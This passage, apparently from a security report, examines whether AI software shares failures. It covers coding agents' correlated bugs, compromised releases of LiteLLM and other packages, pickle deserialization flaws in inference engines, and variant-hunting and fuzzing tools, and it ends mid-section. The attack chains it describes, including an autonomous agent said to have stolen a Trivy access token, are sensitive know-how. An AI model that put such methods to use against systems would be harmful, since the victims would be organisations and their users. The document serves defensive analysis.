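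Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, separate rankings do well partly because their errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan consider that independence unrealistic, since people share prejudices and companies train algorithms on overlapping data. The more the errors overlap, the less information a second ranking adds. The same doubt applies to the premise that different software has different flaws.

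They also note that a shared algorithm can combine many opinions. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, with each firm estimating the candidates' value with some error. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates made the best hires, separate algorithms came a close second, and a shared algorithm that used a single estimate did worst. Combining estimates this way, called an ensemble, may be expensive in practice because someone still has to produce each one. A software developer could do something similar by running several programs and comparing their answers.

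They find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. When everyone sees the same results and picks whatever looks best, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another try. In their simulations, groups that kept their results to themselves identified the better of two options more often than one large group that shared everything. Software developers could face a similar problem if they all settled on one inference engine, because nobody would produce the results that might show it to be inferior.

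### Testing whether shared components produce shared failures

Most of these arguments assume that shared parts lead to shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this for machine-learning models. Its "component-sharing hypothesis" is that if several decision-makers build their models from the same parts, the models will more often fail the same people.

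Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed share of people whom every model gets wrong by the share they would expect if the models' errors were independent. The observed share alone would not test this, because less accurate models have more errors in common by chance. If two models are each wrong about 10% of people, independent errors would overlap for about 1% of people. If the errors overlap for about 3%, the ratio is three. A ratio of one means that the models fail together as often as chance predicts.

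The first experiment compared models trained on the same people's records with models each trained on different people's records from the same dataset. From a set of 1,000 German credit records, the researchers trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain amount. From US census records, they trained three models, to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance. They ran the comparison with four types of model and averaged the results over 25 trials.

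Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records. The effect appeared across the datasets and types of model, although in some cases separate records led to as many joint failures or more. Average error rates were almost identical with shared and separate records, so comparing only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was also mostly invisible in averages for racial groups, because the models were failing the same individuals and not the same groups.

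The second experiment tested pretrained models and gave mixed results. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and others built on CLIP, an existing image model. Under the hypothesis, the models built on CLIP should fail together more often because they have more in common, but the models trained from scratch did. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned only from the celebrity photographs and had all picked up the oddities of that collection, whereas CLIP had already learned from a much larger one. If so, the models trained from scratch also failed together because of something they shared, a narrow dataset.

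In text classification, the method of adapting a shared model affected how often the resulting classifiers failed together. Four classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa failed together most when the researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. They failed together less when the researchers retrained all of RoBERTa's weights, and about as little when the researchers changed only 0.08% of them. The number of weights two models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

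Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, offer a theoretical reason why results may vary. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the starting weights. If that randomness causes a model to get a case wrong, retraining on the same data may produce a model that gets it right, and enough separately trained models are unlikely to all fail. But the error may instead come from a gap in the data. If a dataset contains no qualified applicants from some small group, every model trained on it may reject such applicants, and nothing in the data can correct the error. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data reduces this risk. Developers who train different models on one dataset may therefore be less likely to all fail because of randomness in training, but they are still exposed to the same gaps in the data.

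Bommasani and colleagues' study supports the hypothesis for training data but only partly for pretrained models. It measured prediction errors, so its results don't show how often a flaw in a shared library leads to a break-in. In software, two copies of a program almost certainly contain the same mistakes, but it is less clear whether two programs written separately contain different ones.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

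Long before AI developers did, engineers had a practical reason to ask whether different programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail rarely and independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they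 would have if their failures were independent. Advocates of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed the disciplined process the method requires.

Programs can fail together even if their developers share nothing except the task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, both fail on 0.01% of them. Now suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of those and none of the rest. Each still fails on 1% overall, but both fail on 0.1%, which is ten times as many. The increase in the joint failure rate equals the covariance between the programs' failure probabilities across inputs.

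*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. Five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, were given the original specification. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they made 69 attempts, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 tests. More than half of the 48 programs then made no mistakes in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

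That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the number expected by chance was less than three, and there were 419.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The error appeared in programs in all three languages and from several coding agents, though none of the accepted programs from Codex failed on any case. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed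 on exactly the same cases.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. They present this as strong evidence for N-version programming, but much of the gain came from outvoting the one poor program, which accounts for 56% of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, averaging about 416 cases each, because voting can't correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs make.

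Neither experiment shows how much of the overlap comes from the specification and how much from the programmers' similar training. All the versions in each experiment followed the same specification, and Ron and colleagues traced some of the smaller errors to its ambiguity about angles. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) notes that people often suggest the shared specification as a cause, but its author knows of no published study that tests this. Both experiments also used a single small program with a lot of geometry, which is very different from an inference engine.

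Still, they weaken the premise that different software has different flaws. A frontier lab that writes its own engine may repeat mistakes that vLLM's programmers made, particularly in the parts that are hard for everyone. AI coding tools could increase the overlap. Ghanem argues that two organisations with separate staff, management and finances can still have the same blind spots if they use the same AI model. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured it for AI developers' software.

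Writing software separately protects developers much better against a malicious release of a shared package than against accidental flaws. A developer that writes its own replacement never installs the malicious release, even if its program has all the same flaws as the package.

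## Attacks delivered through a compromised package

A compromised release is a version of a genuine package that contains an attacker's harmful code. It has the usual name and a new version number, and users receive it as a normal update. An ordinary vulnerability does harm only if an attacker finds and can reach it, but with a compromised release, the victims' own computers download and run the harmful code.

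Frequent updating protects developers from old vulnerabilities but exposes them to compromised releases. Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of Postbox, the invented library, and the registry removes it two hours later. A company that fetches the newest version in hourly builds will certainly install it. A company that updates once a month, at a random time, has about a one in 365 chance of installing it, and a company that has pinned an older version will not install it.

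If a compromised release has copied a company's passwords, the attacker can still use them after the release is removed, until the company replaces them.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, some with names easily mistaken for those of popular ones. The attacker then has to get someone to install the new package, whereas a compromised release of a popular package can reach people who already use it.

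An early case in AI software, in December 2022, involved PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions its developers publish every day. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed PyPI's copy instead. According to the PyTorch team's announcement, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's program, which sent out files including the SSH keys used to log in to other machines. The attacker did not break into any PyTorch account, because this technique, called dependency confusion, requires only the name of a package that PyPI doesn't yet have.

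### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM after compromising a different tool, Trivy. Programmers can use LiteLLM as a Python library or a gateway, and PyPI normally records 15 to 20 million installs of it a week.

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines. The security company Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad access to the files and settings around it. These often include passwords and keys, so anyone who controls the scanner can read them.

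In late February, someone exploited a badly configured script in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token, which works like a password. SOCRadar, another security company, attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced the affected credentials, but the replacement was incomplete. A criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to tamper with Trivy's releases.

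LiteLLM's pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it picked up the altered scanner automatically. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe two further mistakes by the company (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI. The scanning step could therefore read credentials it did not need.

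The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI on 24 March. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the main branch of the project's public repository, so a user who read the source there would not have detected the attack.

The two versions differed in when the harmful code ran. In 1.82.7 it was in the file for LiteLLM's gateway, and SOCRadar notes that a program had to import LiteLLM to trigger it. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file. Python looks for such files whenever it starts and can run instructions in them, so installing the package was enough to let the code run, even in programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. Checking whether a program uses the affected part of a library can rule out many accidental flaws, but it doesn't help against code that runs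 this way.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords, cloud service credentials and other secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* adds that the malware installed a backdoor that would let the attackers return, and that it could spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.

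If a victim maintains other software, the malware may also find the keys for publishing it, which gives the attackers another package to compromise. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials. The Trivy compromise also led to a malicious release of telnyx, a Python package for a telephone and messaging service. This resembles the cascades that worried critics of the Windows monoculture, but a worm can only spread to victims that run the same software. TeamPCP could move from a scanner to a gateway that shared no code with it because the scanner could read the gateway's keys.

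### How long the malicious versions were available

Accounts of the March attack differ on how long people could install the two versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. Snyk says PyPI quarantined the package, which blocked further installs, at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine.

PyPI's figure for the time between upload and quarantine is the most reliable because its own staff handled the quarantine. PyPI received the first report one hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the 40-minute figure can't be right. The download count also suggests a longer period. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would have had only about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes.

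LiteLLM also allows for a longer period in its own advice, telling users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time the company and PyPI had deleted the packages. The quarantine stopped PyPI, the main source, from supplying the malicious versions after about two and a half hours, but a company that keeps its own store of downloaded packages could have gone on installing them from there. The longer window is therefore sensible for finding victims.

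PyPI used the same numbers to estimate how many users were open to the attack. At the usual rate, there would have been about 258,000 installs during the two hours and 32 minutes, and the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions were 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. This suggests that pinning protected roughly half of the installs, assuming that the rate that day was typical and that nobody downloaded the malicious versions just to study them.

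According to LiteLLM, the attack did not affect customers of its hosted service, people who installed from the source on GitHub, or users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs. The Docker image was safe because its dependencies were pinned to specific versions. But some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk, because tools for building AI agents can install it as a transitive dependency.

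### The breach at Mercor

Mercor pays specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce and check training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the end of March 2026, Mercor told the news site TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise and had moved quickly to contain the incident.

An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data and shared samples. Mercor did not say whether this claim was connected to the LiteLLM incident, or whether anyone had obtained data about its customers or contractors. It was unclear how Lapsus$ would have benefited from an attack by TeamPCP. Mercor's statement is good evidence that the compromised package caused a security incident at the company, but the account of what was in the stolen data came from the extortion group.

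WIRED reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI told the magazine that it had not stopped its projects with Mercor but was investigating whether the incident had exposed its proprietary training data. It said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic had not responded when WIRED published its article.

The three labs were at risk because they had hired the same supplier, which used LiteLLM. None of this shows that the labs installed it themselves. Instructions to the people who write training data can reveal what a lab is trying to teach its next model, and a supplier may hold such instructions from several competitors. A lab that writes all its own software could still lose this information through a package on a contractor's computer, and even a complete inventory of the lab's software dependencies wouldn't list that package.

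### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, numbered 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake almost five months earlier. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file from view and listed its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

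On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the agent system. The system held a GitHub token because the agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions, far more than the agents needed. The attacker could use it to change any of the company's repositories. The attacker then ran scripts in internal repositories to steal two engineers' tokens.

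The attacker first tried and failed to get approval for a change to the release process. On 21 October, they instead used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), they made the pipeline take its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm".

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could now start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the original rule might not have stopped the attack, since someone with the owner's token could have removed it.

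After attackers bypassed its pipeline in March, LiteLLM rebuilt it with separate environments and stronger checks. In October, however, an attacker controlled the account that sent the pipeline its instructions. LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so checking its signature would not have revealed the attack.

The pipeline published malicious Docker images as well as the PyPI package, so users of the official image, who had been safe in March, were now at risk too. The images appeared at 11:46 UTC, and LiteLLM had removed them by 14:20. The PyPI package was available for a shorter time, from about 11:40 until PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

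The Hacker News dates the first outside report of the October attack to 12:06 UTC, 26 minutes after the release, compared with 79 minutes in March. But PyPI then took 77 minutes to quarantine the package, slightly longer than the 72 minutes it took in March. LiteLLM's staff didn't learn of the October release until shortly before 13:00 UTC, which is 6 a.m. in California.

Both attacks depended on credentials that someone already knew were at risk. Aqua Security had not replaced all of its credentials, and LiteLLM left its master key active for 136 days. Both mistakes harmed other organisations that had no way to know about them. A LiteLLM user could not see whether an internal key had leaked, or whether Aqua Security, which made LiteLLM's scanner, had replaced all of its credentials.

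### From downloads to confirmed breaches

Reports of these attacks often give one large number for their impact, but that number may count downloads, exposed organisations, stolen credentials or breaches. A download means only that a registry sent out a copy of the package. An organisation is exposed if the compromised release ran on one of its machines. Attackers may then steal credentials from that machine, and a breach occurs if they use those credentials to enter the organisation's systems or take its data.

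Downloads of a compromised package usually outnumber the companies that install it, and only some of those companies lose keys that an attacker can use. An automated pipeline may download the same package dozens of times a day for a single company. Some of those downloads go to temporary machines that hold no useful secrets, and some stolen keys expire before anyone tries them. Download counts can also understate exposure, since a company may download a package once and then copy it to hundreds of machines.

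The best-known estimate of exposure from the March attack comes from CloudSEK, a security company, which reported in August that the attack had affected about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK pieced these figures together from stolen data that the attackers had left in public, according to *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026). SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) names Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected, but relays CloudSEK's warning that the figures are a reconstruction and need independent verification. Ofonagoro (2026) writes only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials, although the headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, is more definite.

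The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads, so the pipelines can't each have downloaded a malicious version from PyPI. Some may have used stored copies, or the figure may include pipelines that the attackers could have reached with stolen credentials. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how many pipelines ran the malware or how many break-ins occurred.

The evidence on the October attack is strongest for stolen credentials. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports findings from the security company Wiz, which put downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to find out which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as the pattern of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models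 on someone else's account at the owner's expense.

| Stage | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | More than 119,000, counted by PyPI | About 49,000, according to Wiz |
| Exposed organisations | About 2,500, reconstructed by CloudSEK | Unknown |
| Stolen credentials | Some, number unknown | Some, in use within about 4.5 hours |
| Confirmed breaches | An incident at Mercor, extent unconfirmed | None public by 26 October |

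The last row depends on what victims choose to disclose. Five days after the October release appeared, Martin had found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach from it. But the owner of an AWS account may discover an intruder only when the bill arrives, and may then settle the matter privately. By 23 November, LiteLLM had listed posts about changes to its releases and an outside security review, but none whose title announced a victim. This adds little evidence that there were no victims, because victims would normally make any such announcement themselves.

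The two download figures don't show that the October attack did less damage either. They come from different organisations, which may count differently, and Wiz's figure covers only the package, although the October attack also spread through Docker images. The damage also depends more on the value of what the attackers found than on the number of copies downloaded. One download on a machine with publishing keys can lead to another compromised package, as happened to LiteLLM, which used Trivy in its pipeline.

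Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker was still unidentified when Martin wrote.

### Cases at AI labs

OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that one of its pipelines had run a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. The pipeline, which OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications, downloaded and ran the package on 31 March. The pipeline had access to the certificate that identifies an application as OpenAI's. With that certificate, an attacker could have made a harmful program look like a genuine copy of ChatGPT.

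OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of the order of the pipeline's steps. It replaced the certificate anyway and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. The incident is therefore a confirmed exposure, but not a confirmed theft or breach. It is better evidence about a frontier lab than anything from the LiteLLM attacks because the lab itself described what ran and where. The library was a general one that web programmers use every day, so a study limited to AI packages would have missed it.

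Attackers can also reach developers through a package that an AI lab publishes. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which programs use to call models from the French developer Mistral. A further *Security Update* (2026) from LiteLLM, which also calls Mistral's models, says its own users were safe because LiteLLM sends requests directly and never installs Mistral's package. The compromise put the package's users at risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone reached Mistral's models or the systems that run them.

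## Vulnerabilities copied from one project to another

Developers who copy code out of a package avoid any malicious updates to it, but they copy any flaws in the code. A copied flaw is a vulnerability variant, meaning the same underlying flaw in a different place.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines variants by the path that an attacker's data takes through a program, from where it enters to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. Two flaws are variants if their paths begin and end in the same kind of place and the same kind of input triggers them, even if the code in between looks different.

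Projects may also share a vulnerability without copying, because their teams separately wrote the same design and left out the same check. For example, many training tools have a web page where a user types the location of a model for the server to load, and each team has to remember that the location might lead to a malicious file. Or two teams may write different programs that call the same unsafe library function because it is convenient.

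The origin affects how hard the variants are to find. A search for matching lines can find copied code, and a search for a function's name can find the programs that call it. A reimplemented design may share no text with the original, so finding it requires working out what the program does.

### ShadowMQ

In November 2025, Oligo Security disclosed a group of related flaws in inference engines that it named ShadowMQ. An engine that runs a large model is often split into several programs, which may run on different machines. Many engines send messages between these programs with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version includes a function, recv_pyobj(), that receives a message and immediately unpickles it, so anyone who can send it a message can run commands on the receiving machine.

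In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed this function in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for language models, where the connection was open to the network and required no login. After reporting it to Meta, they looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in five more projects. The table shows each project's status when Oligo published its findings.

| Project | Disclosed | Repair | Status in November 2025 |
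|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON | Repaired |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer, safe engine the default | Flaw remained in the old engine |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | Added a check on who sent each message | Repaired |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack | Repaired |
| SGLang | No separate date given | Incomplete changes | Partly repaired |
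| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | No separate date given | None | Unrepaired |

Meta and Modular removed the cause of the vulnerability by using JSON and msgpack, data formats that have no instruction for calling a function. NVIDIA's check requires each message to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, which blocks outsiders' messages as long as the key stays secret.

Oligo sells software that detects attacks of this kind, so it has a reason to make them look serious. The CVE numbers that The Hacker News lists for four of the projects support Oligo's main finding, but the two accounts differ on some details. Oligo says the vLLM flaw is fixed, whereas The Hacker News says it is unfixed but avoided by the change of default. If The Hacker News is right, an operator who still chose the old engine would have been exposed. Oligo also cites a critical severity rating of 9.3 out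 of 10 for the TensorRT-LLM flaw, from the National Vulnerability Database, while The Hacker News gives 8.8, which is below the critical range.

The evidence of copying is also weaker than Oligo's summary suggests, since the summary attributes the whole chain to one project copying another's code. SGLang's file identifies vLLM as its source, and Oligo found that Max Server had borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo doesn't identify a source for the code in TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve, or trace any code from Llama Stack to the others. Oligo found the flaw first in Llama Stack, but the flaw may not have originated there. Some of these teams may have independently chosen the same convenient function.

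Oligo also searched the internet for the greeting that ZeroMQ programs exchange and found thousands of reachable connections. Any program that uses ZeroMQ sends this greeting, including those that never unpickle a message, so the number doesn't measure how many inference engines were open to attack. Oligo said some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers, but didn't say how many. It recorded demonstration attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but described no real break-in through the flaws.

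### The same flaw in new parts of SGLang

A flaw can also spread within one project, as later happened in SGLang. On 5 November 2025, the month Oligo published, SGLang's programmers added a module for generating images and video. The module's message broker, a program that passes jobs to the model, unpickled everything it received. The broker also accepted connections from any network the machine was on, even if the operator had specified a narrower setting.

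A researcher at Orca Security, which sells security software, found the flaw in February 2026. He found the same pattern in a second module, maintained by a different SGLang team, that splits a model's work between machines. SGLang's code contained more than 20 calls that unpickled data. Both modules were off by default, so an ordinary text-only installation was not exposed, and Orca knew of no attacks.

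SGLang's maintainers did not answer Orca or CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC therefore wrote its own patch, which limited the broker to connections from the same machine and tried to read each message as msgpack, using pickle only if that failed. As Orca pointed out, an attacker's pickle message would fail to parse as msgpack and then be read with pickle anyway, so only the limit on connections would have stopped a remote attack. SGLang repaired both modules in version 0.5.10, according to CERT/CC's revised notice of April 2026.

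The same pattern soon turned up in other modules. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported that a scheduler unpickled messages and accepted outside connections by default. CERT/CC again had no reply from the maintainers. According to Antiproof, the research group that found the flaw, the default in the code allowed only local connections, but every serving example in SGLang's installation guide used a setting that opened the scheduler to the network, so users who copied an example exposed their own schedulers.

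Antiproof found the broker flaw independently and reported it on 10 March, a day before Orca published. Since two teams found the same flaw within about five weeks, an attacker could plausibly have found it too.

In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the pattern in a backup system for large models. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but the setting that controlled the change still defaulted to pickle on 30 July, when CERT/CC published six more flaws. One of these bypassed a filter that SGLang had added to block dangerous functions in pickle data. The filter blocked only the functions on a list, so an attacker could name one that was missing.

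When CERT/CC published the July flaws, it knew of no patch for any of them. Action1, which sells patching software, says on its page *CVE-2026-14890* that a patch is now available for the backup system.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang from October that does not belong to this family. A filter function runs Python code supplied by an attacker. The flaw affects versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, so it first appeared in the release that repaired the broker.

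In November, an intruder used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that runs models for customers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder took over one inference server, moved from there to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They could also have seen users' requests as the server processed them, including those in its confidential mode. The incident shows how much an attacker can reach from a single engine, but isn't evidence that anyone has exploited ShadowMQ.

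Other projects have had similar flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) describes a flaw in which LightLLM, another inference engine, unsafely rebuilds objects from untrusted data. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) describes the same type of flaw in messages between LMCache's processes. It lists versions before 0.5.6 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.6 contains the fix that was missing earlier in October. Neither record identifies where the code came from, so these flaws may have arisen without copying.

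### How often flaws recur

Dong and colleagues looked for variants across a much wider range of software. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable AI software, including inference engines, training tools and frameworks for building agents. They also collected 251 vulnerabilities made public since January 2024 in 18 projects, 232 of which had enough detail to show how an attack worked.

The most common pattern across projects was a request that exhausts a model server's resources, with 16 vulnerabilities in four projects. Another 13, also in four projects, let attackers bypass access controls. Eleven vulnerabilities in seven projects let attackers make a server fetch any web address they supplied, which can expose pages on a company's internal network to them. Nine vulnerabilities in five projects came from rebuilding objects unsafely while loading a model.

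Together these patterns cover 49 vulnerabilities, about a fifth of those with enough detail. Dong and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities by how they work, not by the history of the code, so this isn't a count of copied flaws. They also didn't compare AI projects with other software, where access control failures are common too. Most of the 688 repositories contributed no vulnerabilities, possibly because nobody had looked closely at them.

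One example shows how the same flaw can arise in two different programs. LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for fine-tuning models, has a web page where a user can enter the location of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The program passed that location to torch.load, PyTorch's function for loading saved models, without a check to stop harmful code from running. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server by entering the location of a malicious file.

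Another fine-tuning tool, ms-swift, had a similar page, but it put the location into a text command and had the operating system run that command. This started a second program, which eventually called torch.load, again without the check. A tool that traces function calls from the web page could not follow them past the text command. The two projects had written the same feature separately, and both relied on the same unsafe function.

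Variants can be even more common within a project. The agent framework LlamaIndex has separate modules for different databases, and Dong and colleagues counted more than 17 variants of one flaw among them. Two of them, for example, inserted a document's name directly into a command that deletes database records, so an attacker could write a name that changed the command.

### Searching for variants

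Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a tool that searches other projects for variants of a known flaw. One AI agent describes how the known flaw works and what each part of the project being searched does. A second agent inspects the parts that serve a similar purpose to the flawed code, then the parts connected to them. A third tries to confirm each suspected flaw, where possible by attacking a copy of the program in an isolated environment.

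They tested the tool with eight known flaws on 20 repositories and compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the warnings of a conventional code scanner. They then checked every reported flaw by hand.

| Tool | Real flaws found | False alarms | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 |
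| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 |

About three-quarters of InfraScope's 31 reports were correct, compared with two-fifths for the other tools. InfraScope also processed less than a seventh as much text as Claude Code. Twelve of its findings, in ms-swift and two other projects, came from the LLaMA-Factory flaw.

Most of the false alarms involved features that were dangerous by design. For example, InfraScope flagged a robot-simulation program for running any code its user typed into a notebook, which is the purpose of a notebook.

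InfraScope missed 65% of the 69 real flaws in the comparison. The true share is probably higher, because the comparison includes only flaws that at least one of the three tools found. Many misses occurred because InfraScope was limited to three rounds of inspection per project. The speech program GPT-SoVITS accounted for the most, and InfraScope found the relevant flaws there after eight rounds, at about three times the cost.

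The researchers also decided for themselves which flaws were real. They report more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate search of the agent program OpenClaw. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them.

These results are more useful to an attacker, who needs only one exploitable flaw, than to a maintainer, who needs to find them all. Most of InfraScope's reports led to an exploitable flaw, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a project is safe.

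### Bugs that inference engines have in common

Most bugs in inference engines are not security flaws, but they provide a larger sample for testing whether separate projects make the same mistakes. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from reports that vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, llama.cpp, DeepSpeed and MLC-LLM had closed by December 2024.

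Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms and unexpected output 13%. The rest were mostly failed features, poor performance and programs that stopped responding. The researchers sorted the causes into 28 types. Mistakes in the engine's own functions, such as an incorrectly written calculation, accounted for 41%. Problems with chips, software versions or other libraries accounted for 29%, and configuration problems for 23%. In 98 cases the cause was an incompatible version, often after another library had changed. This gives developers a practical reason to pin old versions.

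Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of symptoms and causes was similar across the engines, with correlations above 0.5 (1 would be a perfect match). They interpret this as a sign of common bug patterns. However, the correlations compare how often each type of bug occurs. Two engines can both crash often on unfamiliar chips without sharing a single bug, so separate teams struggling with the same difficult job would explain the result at least as well as copying would.

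In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for security problems directly. They used a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on automatically varied inputs to see what makes it fail. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies the timing and overlap of requests because engines process many users' requests together and reuse intermediate results to save work. It then repeats any suspicious run to rule out chance.

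GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang after testing each for eight hours with a small model. Developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers. Of the 13 in the researchers' breakdown, seven let one request corrupt another's data, four let one user slow down others, and two stopped the server. Both engines had at least one failure of each type, though the individual flaws differed.

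None of the attacks needed a malformed request. In one case, a user received a wrong value that the engine had taken from somebody else's request. In another, a single unusual request to vLLM made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of their answers.

The overlap suggests that sharing work between users is risky in any engine. But SGLang has also copied code from vLLM, and fuzzing shows only how a program behaves, not whether two engines fail in the same way because of a common design or copied code.

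### Why repairs travel worse than flaws

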